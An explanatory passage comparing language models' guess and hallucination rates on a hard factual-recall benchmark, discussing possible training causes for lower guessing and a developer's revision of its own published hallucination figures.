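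OpenAI made a similar improvement. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a guess rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Although GPT-6 Astra abstained more, its accuracy was 4 points higher. The improvement did not continue with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose guess rate on the updated questions was 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's 50%.

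These changes are too large and erratic to come from gaps in the training text, which close slowly as models grow. They fit the view that developers set a model's tendency to guess after pretraining, deliberately or not. A guess rate of 4% in a model that fails to answer half the questions also rules out the strong claim that language models cannot avoid guessing.

But the scores don't show the cause. Google may have rewarded abstention during training, as *TruthRL* did, or used demonstrations matched to what the model knows, as Gekhman and colleagues did. It may have improved the model's ability to recognise its own likely errors, or only changed the confidence threshold above which the model answers. Telling the last two apart would require measuring, at several thresholds, how many right answers the model gives up for each wrong one it avoids, and a single guess rate covers only one threshold.

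The rate also depends on the questions. Argon's rate was 15% on the old set and 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. Contamination probably doesn't explain the high scores, because Artificial Analysis found almost no difference between models' results on public and private questions. The test covers difficult factual recall, and a model that abstains there might still invent a detail in a summary.

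Developers' own figures can look very different. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and, a few hours later, as 2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance. A guess rate of 51% is compatible with a hallucination rate of 2%, because a guess rate leaves out every question the model answers correctly, and the questions in AA-Omniscience are deliberately hard. On both measures, GPT-6 Astra hallucinated less than its predecessor, by a factor of almost two in guess rate and nearly five in OpenAI's revised hallucination rate.
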